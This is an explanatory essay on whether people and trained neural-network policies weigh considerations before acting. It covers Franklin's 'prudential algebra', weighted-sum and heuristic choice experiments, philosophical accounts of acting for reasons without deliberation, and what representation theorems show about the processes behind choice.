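# Do people and learned policies weigh considerations before they act?

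## What weighing, deliberation and non-deliberative action mean

Most accounts of practical reasoning, the thinking by which people decide what to do, say that an agent gathers considerations for and against each option, judges how much each one counts, and acts on the balance. Benjamin Franklin described this process plainly in a September 1772 letter to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked his advice on an important decision. Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, headed "Pro" and "Con", and list motives under each for three or four days. He then estimated their weights and struck out those that cancelled, such as a pro and an equally heavy con, or one pro and two lighter cons. He judged the balance from what remained, and acted on it if another day or two brought nothing new of importance. He called this method "moral or prudential algebra", though he conceded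 that reasons lack the precision of algebraic quantities.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, people who reason about action try to assess and weigh the considerations for and against their options, from the standpoint of someone who has to act. A consideration here is anything that counts for or against an option, such as the rent when someone is choosing a flat.

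### From Franklin's columns to a formula

Decision theorists write the same idea as a sum. Give each option o a score xᵢ(o) on each attribute i, with higher scores better, and give each attribute a weight wᵢ for how much it counts, with the weights adding up to one. The value of an option is then

V(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ(o)

and the chooser takes the option with the highest value. Suppose a renter cares about rent, commute and light, and has two flats to choose from.

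| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent (cheaper scores higher) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Commute (shorter scores higher) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Light | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum V | | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Weighing picks flat B, and so does Franklin's crossing-out. A's lead on rent is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and B's lead on commute is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the renter strikes out both. That leaves B ahead by its lead on light, which is worth 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A renter who looks only at the rent takes flat A. This renter is using a heuristic, a rule that ignores part of the information. Psychologists have proposed a version of this rule, called take-the-best, as a theory of how people actually choose.

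A renter who uses the formula makes more assumptions than Franklin's letter required. She must assume that good scores on some attributes can make up for a bad score on another. She must also assume that each attribute contributes the same amount whatever the others are. This fails if a long commute brings her home after dark, when the light in the flat is worth nothing to her. A weight also has meaning only relative to a scale. If every flat costs nearly the same, but she still scores the cheapest 1 and the most expensive 0, a weight of 0.5 on cost lets a trivial saving count for half the decision.

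### As-if, implicit and explicit weighing

"She weighed the rent against the light" can be a claim about her choices, a process inside her, or her conscious thinking. Each claim needs different evidence.

As-if weighing is the claim that a weighted sum of considerations predicts a person's choices, whatever produced them. To support it, a researcher fits weights to some of the renter's choices and checks that they predict her next ones. It would count against the claim if she reliably took flat A over B, B over C, and C over A. No assignment of values to the flats can reproduce those choices, because A would need a higher value than C and also a lower one.

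A model can fit a choice well and still misdescribe how it was made. A conference organiser, writing in the Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting*, compared two hotels on four features with weights of 10, 6, 3 and 1. The hotels tied on the cost of the package. Hotel A scored 12 points lower on meeting facilities but 15 and 5 points higher on the other two features, for a net lead of 8. The organiser chose hotel A, but said the reason was that it was the only one adequate on every feature. Anyone who saw only the choice and the weights would have inferred that the organiser used a weighted sum.

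In *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) simulated a chooser who consults only one attribute per decision, drawn at random, with more important attributes more likely to be drawn. Applied to the flats, this chooser would decide on rent half the time, on commute three times in ten, and on light otherwise. They simulated thousands of choices between job candidates and estimated the weights behind them. The estimated weights looked the same as those of a somewhat error-prone chooser who computes the whole sum.

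Implicit weighing means that some process inside the decider combines several considerations without conscious thought or written reasoning. The pattern of choices is not enough to show this. Evidence must also come from, for example, the decider's accuracy and speed or its internal activity. Evidence that only one consideration ever affects the decision would count against implicit weighing.

People can choose as if they were weighing several attributes, in less time than they would need to do the arithmetic. In *Fast and effective* (Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher, 2018), 26 participants chose between job candidates based on three to five attributes with stated weights. They took about 1.5 seconds per choice and chose correctly about 86% of the time. A weighted sum best fitted the choices of 59% of participants, while take-the-best was the best fit for 29%. Someone using only one attribute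 could in principle produce such a pattern, so Atun and colleagues ran a similar task with 54 people and looked for signs that would distinguish the two processes.

One test was accuracy, since the random one-attribute rule finds the better candidate only 73% of the time when there are three attributes. A variant that moves to another attribute when the candidates are nearly level on the first reaches about 83%. Of the 37 people whose three-attribute choices resembled weighted sums, 16 were more accurate than either version could plausibly be. For the other 21, the test was response time. Someone who consults a single attribute should answer faster when the candidates differ sharply on the separate attributes, even if their weighted totals are equally close. These participants did not. The average correlation between those differences and response time was 0.05, whereas the one-attribute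 rule predicts a clearly negative correlation. Across the whole group, answers came faster as the gap between the weighted totals widened, as expected if people compare the totals.

That is fairly strong evidence for implicit weighing in most of these participants, though the conditions were very favorable to it. The experimenters fixed the weights, showed every score in one small table and told people after each choice whether they had been right. Someone choosing an apartment to rent isn't given the weights. Even with this help, about a third of the participants relied on the most important attribute.

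Explicit weighing, as in Franklin's case, means combining considerations in conscious thought, speech or writing. Philosophers often reserve the word "deliberation" for this. In *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, Hambly describes deliberation as a conscious and voluntary activity aimed at making up one's mind, in which a person brings to mind and weighs whatever she sees as bearing on her options. Meditating until an answer arrives would not count, however good the answer. Hambly also holds that deliberating requires normative concepts such as *reason* or *ought*. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein disagrees, arguing that someone deciding where to eat lunch can weigh considerations and reach a decision without using any such concept. Hambly replies that if we list everything that bears on whether we *ought* to eat at a certain restaurant, we will find nothing else that bears on whether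 *to* eat there, so the things weighed must have been reasons.

The test shows that the two lists match. It is less clear that whoever uses the list must understand what makes its items reasons, which is the point that matters for animals and machines. To compare them with people, it is better to define deliberation more loosely, as a process before action that compares at least two options by what counts for and against them. This definition does not specify a medium or require concepts.

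A person can weigh considerations explicitly without the weighing settling what they do. In his autobiography, Franklin recalls talking himself out of vegetarianism over a plate of fried fish, and remarks that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, since one can then find a reason for anything one has a mind to do. To show that weighing on a sheet of paper settled a choice, one would have to show that different entries would have led to a different decision. Evidence that the choice was fixed before the first entry would count against this. A person can also complete an explicit weighing and then act against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who judges that they should go back to work on a paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour.

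The feeling of having deliberated also doesn't reveal much about the underlying calculation. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks, each rated by four experts with known track records. They told one group to decide spontaneously and the other to reflect and take their time. The reflective group took longer on average (9.2 seconds against 5.6), described their approach as more conscious, and chose correctly slightly more often (91% against 87%). But the mix of strategies that best explained people's choices, timing and confidence did not differ detectably between the groups. In both, the model that most often fit best was one in which all the ratings influence both options at once until the process settles on one option. Forst and Glöckner caution that they could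 only rank the models they had included, and that other tasks or instructions might bring out a different process. But the experiment does show that we can't infer a step-by-step calculation from the fact that someone decided slowly and felt thoughtful.

### Weighing is not planning

Planning means choosing an action by predicting and evaluating what future actions would lead to. A careful person both plans and weighs, but either can occur alone. The renter who adds up three scores weighs without planning. A satellite navigation system that compares routes only by predicted journey time plans without weighing and without using words. If its owner sets it to trade journey time against tolls, it both plans and weighs.

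In human thought, Hambly distinguishes deliberation, which must decide between competing ends, from reasoning about how to reach an end already settled. Researchers who study learning distinguish model-free from model-based choice. A commuter who turns left because turning left has worked out well before is making a model-free choice, based on a stored value. If she works out from a map that the left turn leads to a closed bridge, her choice is model-based. Evidence that a network looks ahead therefore doesn't settle whether it weighs competing ends, or vice versa. A network shown to represent its future moves might still pursue only one end, and one that balances speed against safety might never look past the present moment.

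### Acting without deliberating

Most of what people do in a day is non-deliberative, meaning that they don't explicitly weigh considerations first, as Franklin did on his sheet. A driver brakes when a child runs into the road. A commuter takes her usual turning, sometimes even on the evening she meant to stop at the shop. Someone in conversation answers at once, in words that suit the listener and the mood, without first comparing possible sentences. Some philosophers argue that some actions must be non-deliberative, because deliberating is itself an action and would otherwise need its own prior deliberation.

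Calling an action non-deliberative excludes only explicit weighing. A fluent reply seems to respond to several considerations together, so it may involve implicit weighing. The driver's foot may respond to only one cue. The commuter may have carefully compared two routes in her first week at work and never since. In that case, weighing explains her action now, but it happened years earlier.

### Policies, and how training produces them

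Computer scientists describe all of these cases with a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. If a driver brakes 99 times in 100 when a child appears, then π(brake | child in road) = 0.99. A weighted sum can also generate a policy. One common method makes the probability of choosing each flat proportional to e^(V/τ), where V is the flat's weighted sum and τ sets how random the choice is. With τ = 0.1, the renter picks flat B about 65% of the time. A lookup table that stored 0.65 for flat B would be the same policy for that pair of flats, because a policy specifies how likely each action is but not the process that produces it.

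A learned policy comes out of training, usually of a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers θ. In training by imitation, the network receives a situation s together with the action a* that an expert took, and the training program shifts θ in the direction that makes a* more probable:

Δθ ∝ ∇ log π(a*|s)

In training by reward, the network acts for itself and the program scores the result. A basic version of the update is

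Δθ ∝ (R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

where R is the reward that followed and b is the reward one would normally expect. Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable, and disappointing ones less so. Neither procedure requires the network to weigh anything. Trained on a thousand lettings, it might come to combine rent, commute and light, or it might find that rent alone gets most of them right. It is also possible that the trade-offs happened during training, spread over many small updates, and that the finished network carries only their outcome, much as the commuter's habit does.

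Engineers call most of the numbers in θ "weights", and each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but that alone does not show that the network weighs considerations. The inputs to a unit may be patches of an image or activity that corresponds to nothing a person could name. The renter's attribute weight for rent, by contrast, is how much rent counts in the final choice.

In the simplest arrangement, a game-playing network chooses a move in a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output. It takes in the board position, passes it through fixed layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for each move. Any deliberation must happen within those layers. Researchers look for it by reading the network's internal activity and by changing that activity to see whether the move changes.

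Other systems combine the network with a search program. DeepMind presented one such system, AlphaZero, in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go. Its network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. The search program followed lines of play forward, ran the network on each new position and chose the move that did best in the search. Anyone can see this lookahead in the code. The same network can also pick a move in one pass without the search, but then nobody can tell from the code whether the network looks ahead.

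A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next word or fragment of a word. The model runs a forward pass to produce each one, which then becomes part of the input to later passes. A reasoning model is a language model trained, often by reward for correct final answers, to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The chain of thought lets the model store an intermediate result and use it later, as Franklin did with his columns. It can look much like his sheet, including the headings, but whether the answer depends on it is an empirical question, as it was with Franklin's reasoning about eating fish.

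The first question is how well Franklin's picture describes people's choices, the processes behind those choices and people's conscious thinking as they decide. The second is whether the same terms can describe a trained network that acts without any visible deliberation.

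## Philosophical arguments over whether acting for reasons requires deliberation

Experiments that measure how often people deliberate before they act can't show whether a driver who brakes without deliberating has acted for a reason, because that depends on what acting for a reason is. If it requires deliberation, most of what people do in a day is not done for a reason. A network that picks its move in a single pass could then never act for a reason, whatever researchers found inside it.

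The philosopher John Doris calls the view that human agency consists in judgement and behaviour ordered by self-conscious reflection "reflectivism". According to a review of his book *Talking to Our Selves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this could be an empirical claim about how people behave or a conceptual claim about how anyone must behave to be an agent. Doris disputes both. Only the conceptual claim would rule out the driver and the network as agents in advance.

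Hardly anyone holds the strongest conceptual claim, that a person acts for reasons only if she has consciously deliberated. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, says he knows of no one who does. His examples are Pete, who takes an umbrella out of habit when he sees thick clouds, and Sue, who jumps into a river to save a drowning child. Probably neither weighs pros and cons, yet both act for a reason. Philosophers disagree about what such people must have in place of deliberation.

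### The guidance condition

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, holds that acting for a reason requires more than a suitable cause, though not deliberation. She argues against the desire-belief model, which philosophers usually trace to Donald Davidson. According to this model, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief that make sense of the action also cause it in the right way. For example, a woman turns the tap because she wants water and believes the tap will give her some. Korsgaard responds with Thomas Nagel's case of a man who has been conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His action is also caused by a desire and a belief. Conditioning him to use a drinks machine instead would correct his behaviour, but Korsgaard thinks it would leave him no more rational, because he still wouldn't see the connection between the coin and the drink.

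Korsgaard concludes that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her to act. This guidance condition is weaker than deliberation because it doesn't require her to compare options. If Pete sees the clouds as a reason to take the umbrella, and takes it because he sees them that way, he meets the condition even if he doesn't consider any reason not to take it.

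Requiring deliberation is attractive because it makes the act the agent's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Korsgaard compares a person to a state with a constitution. On her view, behaviour counts as a full action only when the constitution's procedures produce it, so that we can attribute it to the whole person rather than to some part of her, and hold her responsible. The same entry objects that a state that tried to make everything within its borders its own act would be totalitarian. Liberal states set rules and leave most activity to markets, except in emergencies such as total war. A person might likewise regulate her habits and skills without authoring each thing they produce.

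Schlosser tries to keep what is attractive in Korsgaard's position while requiring less of the agent. He agrees that causing an action is not enough to make something the agent's reason for it, since psychologists have found many unconscious influences on choice that nobody would count as the chooser's reasons. A person can also act on a desire while seeing nothing good in doing so. Schlosser argues that to act for a reason, she must *take* something as a reason, as Pete does with the clouds, but that she can do this without conscious thought.

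### The regress argument

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle gave the classic objection to the view that acting intelligently means first considering how to act and then doing it. Considering is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. If intelligence always had to come from prior consideration, intelligent considering would require earlier considering, and so on, so nobody could ever begin.

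Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder apply the same reasoning to acting for reasons:

1. Deliberating is a voluntary activity.
2. People perform voluntary activities for reasons.
3. Suppose that nobody can do anything for a reason without having deliberated about doing it.
4. Then a renter who deliberates about a flat must already have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about deliberating, and so on.
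5. This series has no first member, so she could never start. But people do deliberate, so the supposition is false.

If each round takes even a second, a thousand rounds take a thousand seconds, and no number of rounds is enough.

Atheist Ethicist (2018), a blog that goes through Arpaly and Schroeder's argument in their book *In Praise of Desire*, lists everyday evidence that deliberating is an action. A person can choose whether to deliberate, a boss can order an employee to think a proposal through, and alcohol impairs deliberation as it impairs driving. The first two points are better evidence than the third, which is weak because alcohol also impairs balance, and balance is not an action.

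Still, not all deliberation starts by choice. The renter may simply start thinking about the flat in the shower. A defender of deliberation could therefore say that the series begins with a thought the renter did not choose to have. But if that thought is to start real reasoning, it must come to her because it bears on the flat. She would then be responding to a reason without having deliberated, which is what Arpaly and Schroeder set out to show. They conclude that all thinking and acting for reasons, including deliberation, must depend on processes that are neither deliberative nor voluntary.

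A defender of the view that acting for reasons requires deliberation might also stop requiring that the deliberation come immediately before the act. Arpaly and Schroeder consider whether past, present or merely possible deliberation would be enough, and argue that each option leads to a regress or a related problem.

Explanations that appeal to past deliberation have the most obvious difficulty. The renter may stop to think before signing a lease because she decided years ago always to do so. But she deliberated then too, and the first time she ever deliberated, she had no earlier deliberation to rely on.

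If the deliberation takes place during the act, the series no longer extends into the past, but each deliberation still requires another at the same time. While she weighs the flat, she must also be weighing whether to weigh it, and whether to weigh that, and so on. The defender could say that one deliberation can cover itself. Then at least one activity needs no separate deliberation, and the defender has to explain why turning a tap does need one.

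A more promising view requires only possible deliberation, so nothing extra has to happen. On this view, the renter might count as acting for a reason because she would have approved of her action had she thought about it. But a cook who snatches her hand from a hot stove by reflex would also have approved, and she did not act for a reason. To exclude the reflex, the defender must add that the consideration actually guided the movement. With that condition added, the imagined deliberation seems to contribute nothing.

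The regress alone proves only that people do some things for reasons without first deliberating. Deliberating itself could be the only such exception. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that deliberating is a typical action, so there is no reason to think other actions work differently. Atheist Ethicist adds the case of a man who points a gun at someone and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded. He acts intentionally, and others blame him precisely because he didn't stop to think. These points make it seem arbitrary to treat deliberating as the only exception, but they don't show how often people act for reasons without deliberating. The reviewer of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents still have several defences.

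### Korsgaard's way of stopping the regress

The guidance condition faces a similar regress. Peter Railton pointed out that if a desire and a belief can simply happen to a person, so can her recognition that they give her a reason. If she needs a second recognition to make the first her own, she will need a third to make the second her own, and so on.

Korsgaard argues that some principles are constitutive of action, meaning that anyone who acts is following them. One is the principle of taking the means to one's ends. Someone who sees that a new job would bring the satisfaction she wants, and treats this as a reason to apply, is already following that principle. She needs no further reason to follow it, because without it she wouldn't be acting. She can still follow it badly, just as someone can swim badly.

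If following such a principle requires the applicant to recognise that it applies to her and to be moved by that recognition, the regress returns. Lewis Carroll made this point about logic in 1895. His tortoise will not draw a conclusion until Achilles adds a premise stating the rule that permits it, and every new premise then calls for another rule. If the applicant can follow the principle without recognising that it applies, then a person can be guided without recognition, and it is unclear why Pete needs recognition to be guided by the clouds.

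Korsgaard could accept different standards for principles and for reasons, but her objection to the conditioned man also applies to principles. Someone might regularly treat means to her ends as reasons by sheer luck, or because her upbringing conditioned her to. If recognition separates rationality from lucky conformity for reasons, it should be needed for principles too. Yet means-end reasoning, like logic, has to rest on steps that a person takes without first recognising a rule that permits them.

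Railton accepts this. He holds that the agent is the whole organism, not an internal manager who supervises her beliefs and desires, and that her acting consists in that organism functioning properly.

Part of Korsgaard's concern is still valid, because people must be able to answer for what they do. Suppose a renter keeps rejecting ground-floor flats and tells herself that they are dark. A friend suggests that she has been afraid of burglars since a break-in, and she realises this is true. She may decide that the fear is a good reason, or reject it and start viewing ground-floor flats. Either way she can answer for her choices, although she hadn't recognised her reason when she made them. If she rejects the fear but still can't bring herself to view one, the fear remains her reason, but she can no longer fully answer for acting on it. On this account, people hold each other to a standard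 of reflection, but not every act involves reflection.

### Skilled action without reflection

From 2005, Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell argued over what guides people when they act skilfully without deliberating. Dreyfus, drawing on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, held that an expert absorbed in an activity responds directly to what the situation calls for, without using concepts or being aware of herself as acting. He thought that beginners reflect, but experts do so only when something goes wrong.

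McDowell agreed that the expert doesn't deliberate, but argued that she still uses concepts when she acts. When a person catches a frisbee, he argued, she is putting into practice her concept of a thing to do, catching *this*. She needs no separate concept for each movement of her arm. A dog may catch the frisbee just as well without any such concept. The main question is whether learning to give and ask for reasons only adds new abilities to the skills people share with animals, or transforms those skills themselves.

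Behaviour alone won't settle this, since the dog and the person both make the catch. The person can say afterwards what she was doing, which favours McDowell if she knew it at the time. Her account is much weaker evidence if she worked it out later, and experts do sometimes make up explanations of their own performances. Dow (2015), in *Just doing what I do*, disputes Dreyfus's view of self-awareness. He looks at how experts merge into a flow of activity, stay immersed in it and come out of it, and argues that none of this rules out awareness of acting.

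Michael Brownstein gives a different argument for unreflective action. Some philosophers hold that automatic behaviour is intentional only if the agent can answer questions such as "Why did you do that?" Brownstein cites the baseball pitcher Steve Blass, who inexplicably lost the ability to throw accurately, as an example of the breakdowns that philosophers often link to overthinking a skill. If paying attention to an action can ruin it, being able to report on the action seems a poor test of whether it was intentional. But a pitcher can know what he is doing without attending to it. Opponents add that automatic control can't explain how separate routines fit together, as when a pitcher adapts each throw to the batter and the state of the game.

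Automatic responses can still be sensitive to norms. Tamar Gendler proposed a mental state more primitive than belief, called "alief", to explain many automatic reactions. Brownstein and Madva (2012), in *The normativity of automaticity*, build on her idea but argue that such states are more sensitive to norms than she claimed. In a companion article, *Ethical automaticity* (2012), they argue that some automatic dispositions contribute to praiseworthy action independently of what the agent would judge on reflection, or even in spite of it.

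In *Skill and Sensitivity to Reasons*, Shepherd (2021) argues that being skilled consists partly in a refined sensitivity to the reasons common in one's field, often acquired through deliberate practice. Because human agents are imperfect, they have to give up some of this sensitivity to be able to succeed. For example, a driver who responded to every relevant feature of a junction might brake too late.

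### Practical reasoning as the structure of an action

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) approaches practical reasoning through the question "Why?", put to someone who is already acting, whereas the views discussed so far treat it as something that happens in the agent before or during the act. A man moving his arm up and down might answer that he is operating a pump, that he is doing so to send water up to a house, and that he is sending the water to poison the people who live there. His answers reveal an order of means and ends in a single action, and he need not have rehearsed any of it beforehand.

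Candace Vogler develops what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the calculative view. On this view, when someone makes a salad, chopping nuts is rational because it is a step towards the finished salad. Continuing to chop after the salad is finished is irrational because it is no longer a step towards anything. Vogler rejects the assumption that a theory of rationality must describe how the mind works. She compares practical reason to logic, where an argument is valid because of how its propositions are related, whatever went through the mind of the person who gave it.

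Michael Thompson makes a related point about the language of desire. "I'm chopping nuts because I'm making a salad" explains one action by a larger one, without mentioning a mental state. Thompson argues that "because I want to make a salad" conveys how far the salad-making has got, although it seems to name a desire that caused the chopping. His reason is that a person can want to make a salad before she has begun or even planned it.

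If Vogler is right, finding that cooks don't deliberate would not refute her account. For the same reason, her account is not evidence for any process inside the cook. It also describes something different from Franklin's balance of pros and cons. Vogler thinks that acting for a reason requires seeing the action as a step towards an end, while other kinds of reasons can shape and control the action but are optional. A cook who cares only about finishing the salad therefore has a reason for every step without weighing anything.

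### Whether deliberation can end in an action

Aristotle held that practical reasoning can end in an action. For example, a man thinks that he needs a covering and that a coat is a covering, and so he makes a coat. Joseph Raz and Sarah Paul think that reasoning sometimes has to stop before the action, because when several options are equally acceptable, reasoning identifies them and the person then simply picks one. Jonathan Dancy defends Aristotle's view in his book *Practical Shape*. He adds that someone who deliberates well does the sort of thing most favoured by all the considerations together, which is close to Franklin's view.

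Schwenkler, in *How Can There Be Reasoning to Action?*, also sides with Aristotle but rejects Dancy's addition. He imagines a parent choosing dinner. The children want sausage but had it two nights ago, chicken is healthy but messy to cook, and tofu is cheap and easy but nobody much likes it. The parent settles on chicken without believing that the case for it is stronger than the case for sausage or tofu. Beliefs don't work like this, since a detective can't reasonably conclude that the butler committed a murder if two other suspects also had the motive and means.

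Schwenkler then questions whether the parent's options have an overall ranking. Health, taste, cost and ease may not be comparable on a common scale. An option can be acceptable because it has enough in its favour and no decisive defect. A dish that one of the children is allergic to has such a defect, however good it tastes. If Schwenkler is right, the weighted sum V(o) may fail to describe even careful, fully explicit deliberation, because there are no weights to put into it. He concedes that he has no decisive argument against an overall ranking, and that such a ranking would neatly explain why some choices feel hard.

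In *Response to Schwenkler*, Dancy (2021) denies that his view makes practical reasoning a search for the greatest value. He distinguishes a consideration's favouring an action from its making the action better. He sees no reason to accept that people can compare options on particular values but not overall. He discusses equal options using the example of Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay. He argues that the ass can reason its way to eating hay, but not to eating the right-hand bale. Whichever bale it eats, it has a reason for eating it, but that reason applies equally to the other.

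The disagreement over whether the final choice counts as reasoning may be partly about what "reasoning" means. The disagreement about overall comparison is more substantial, because it concerns whether people have any means of weighing considerations against each other.

Dancy and Schwenkler agree that deliberation can end in action, but Dancy also says that people often act for reasons without deliberating. He gives the example of having a beer because he is hot and thirsty, which he thinks is too simple to count as reasoning. He also thinks reasons can lead directly to an action, without a judgement about what one ought to do. For example, a teacher can give a paper the grade that its merits support without first judging that it deserves that grade.

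### Acting on an earlier decision

A person can also act without deliberating because she has already deliberated. Suppose the renter compares the two flats on Sunday, decides on flat B, and signs the lease on Tuesday without reconsidering. According to Raz, her decision gives her an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard the other reasons. She then has a reason not to reopen the comparison, although the case for flat B is no stronger than before.

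Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, uses this idea to explain how people divide the work of deliberating between their earlier and later selves. On Ferrero's account, the renter may rely on Sunday's decision instead of deliberating again on Tuesday, but only if she has good grounds to believe that she would reach the same conclusion if she reconsidered the matter then.

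Without Ferrero's condition, having made a decision could give her a reason to do what she would no longer decide to do. Flat B scored 0.64 and flat A 0.58. Suppose Sunday's decision simply added 0.1 to flat B, raising its total to 0.74. On Monday the landlord of flat A cuts the rent, which raises its rent score from 0.8 to 1 and its total to 0.68. Flat A is now better on the merits, but she would still choose flat B because of the bonus. Under Ferrero's condition, once she learns of the rent cut, she no longer has grounds for relying on Sunday's decision and should compare the flats again.

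Ferrero finds the same fault in theories on which people stick to decisions to protect a reputation for steadiness, or to avoid undoing arrangements such as a booked removal van. These incentives are real, but he regards them as ways of managing one's later self, like locking the biscuits away. Other theories treat a decision as a way of breaking ties. They leave it unclear why an arbitrary choice on Sunday should bind anyone on Tuesday, and most decisions don't break ties. John Broome holds that rationality requires people to carry out a decision they haven't repudiated, and explains its persistence by a causal tendency to do what one intends. Ferrero objects that the renter would then govern herself when she decides on Sunday, but on Tuesday her earlier decision would simply cause her to act.

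Someone who acts on an earlier decision also needs some way of noticing when to reconsider it. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) says the difficulty is to reopen deliberation when, and only when, the earlier judgement or intention can't be trusted. If she had to deliberate every day about whether to reconsider, she would use up most of the effort that the decision saved. So she mostly has to trust her decision, and respond without deliberating to signs that she shouldn't trust it.

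Past decisions therefore explain many acts that seem to be done without thought. The commuter's turn is one of them if she still relies on the comparison she made in her first week. Past decisions don't explain what Sue did, since she had made no plan to rescue anyone. They also don't explain the first time a person deliberates.

### What each position would require of a non-human agent

These philosophers wrote mainly about people, so applying their conditions to a trained network requires inference. The guidance condition would be the hardest to meet. Researchers might find that a chess network represents a threat to its king, and that changing this representation changes its move. This would show that the threat guides the move, but not that the network recognises the threat *as a reason*, and Korsgaard would still compare it to the conditioned man. A reasoning model that writes "the king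 is in danger, so I should castle" appears to recognise the reason, but the text would also have to lead it to act.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that acting for reasons requires desire but not deliberation. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they identify desiring something with its being the object of a reward system, which in humans and many other animals is a dopamine system. Training a network by reward looks similar, but the program that scores the network's actions is usually outside the network and often stops running when training ends. On a strict reading of their view, the trained network would then have no desires, though on a looser reading it might, if training had left something inside it that plays the role of a reward system.

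Dreyfus would not require concepts, but he tied skilled coping to having a body and a world to cope with, and a chess network has neither. McDowell would require the act itself to draw on conceptual capacities. A language model that discusses reasons fluently but answers in a single pass, without writing out any reasons, is a hard case for McDowell because its fluency doesn't show that the same capacities shape the quick answer.

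Neither Vogler nor Anscombe would require a system to deliberate before acting for a reason. Vogler would look at the structure of what the system does. If a robot chops nuts for a salad, it should stop when there are enough and do something else if the nuts are already chopped. Anscombe would require more, because on her account an agent acting intentionally knows what it is doing.

A network's training is not an earlier decision in Ferrero's sense, even if the trade-offs happened during training. To rely on past deliberation as the renter does, a system would need grounds for expecting that deliberating again would give the same result, and some way to reconsider when those grounds no longer hold. A fixed policy that stays the same after its situation has changed is closer to the lit fuse.

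Schwenkler's account would allow for a system that doesn't add up considerations. It could discard options with a decisive defect and take any remaining one that served its end well enough. Such a system might fail every test for a weighted sum and still come closer to his account of practical reasoning than one that passed.

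## What a pattern of choices can prove about the process behind it

Schwenkler doubts that the parent choosing dinner has any weights to add up. Decision theorists have proved that if a person's choices are consistent enough, some set of numbers will reproduce them, but these proofs don't show that the person weighed anything before choosing.

### What a representation theorem proves

The best-known of these results, called representation theorems, comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It concerns a person's preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The preferences must meet four conditions:

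- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both come with the same added chance of some third outcome.

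If and only if her preferences meet these conditions, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, called its utility, such that

A ≽ B exactly when Σᵢ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ qᵢ u(xᵢ)

Here A ≽ B means that she likes A at least as much as B, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that A and B give outcome xᵢ.

Suppose a woman prefers a weekend away to a dinner out, and a dinner out to nothing. An experimenter sets u(weekend) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0, then varies the chance of the weekend until she is indifferent between that gamble and a guaranteed dinner. If this happens at 60%, then u(dinner) = 0.6. By the theorem, she should then prefer a 45% chance of the weekend to a 70% chance of dinner, because 0.45 is more than 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If she prefers the dinner gamble, she has broken one of the theorem's conditions.

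The theorem therefore connects some of her choices to others. But the experimenter got the 0.6 from her preferences, so it can't by itself be evidence of what produced them. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, points out that in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of the theory, the chooser doesn't use the utility function to decide. She ranks the lotteries and takes the one she likes best. In Daniel Bernoulli's version, from 1738, she starts with a utility for each outcome, multiplies it by the probability and adds up the results. Someone who followed Bernoulli's steps and someone who always chose by intuition could have identical preferences, and the theorem would then give both the same numbers.

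The numbers are also partly arbitrary. If the experimenter replaced 0, 0.6 and 1 with 10, 13 and 15, every prediction would stay the same. Choices therefore can't show whether one outcome has twice the utility of another, as Dietrich and List (2016) note in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*.

Related theorems on additive conjoint measurement cover options with several attributes, such as flats. Their main condition is that when two flats match on some attributes, the renter's preference between them must not depend on what the shared values are. If her preferences meet this and some technical conditions, and at least three attributes matter to her, each flat can be scored on each attribute so that the total scores reproduce her ranking. Again, the scores summarise her ranking regardless of how she arrived at it.

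Many people don't meet the conditions. Moscati lists evidence that people are often undecided between options, and that their preferences often form cycles when higher payoffs come with lower probabilities. They seem more cautious when they insure their homes than when they insure their cars, and asking the same question in two equivalent ways can produce opposite preferences. These findings count against the claim that people choose as if they were weighing options with one stable set of utilities. Choices can therefore refute the as-if claim, but choices that fit it don't show what process produced them.

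### Whether utilities are mental states

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether there is anything to know beyond the pattern of choices. Dietrich and List call the two sides behaviourists and mentalists. Behaviourists regard preferences and utilities as redescriptions of what people do, while mentalists take them to be psychological states that, like electrons, are real but can't be observed directly. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. On this view, whether the woman calculated or went with her gut is not a question for economics.

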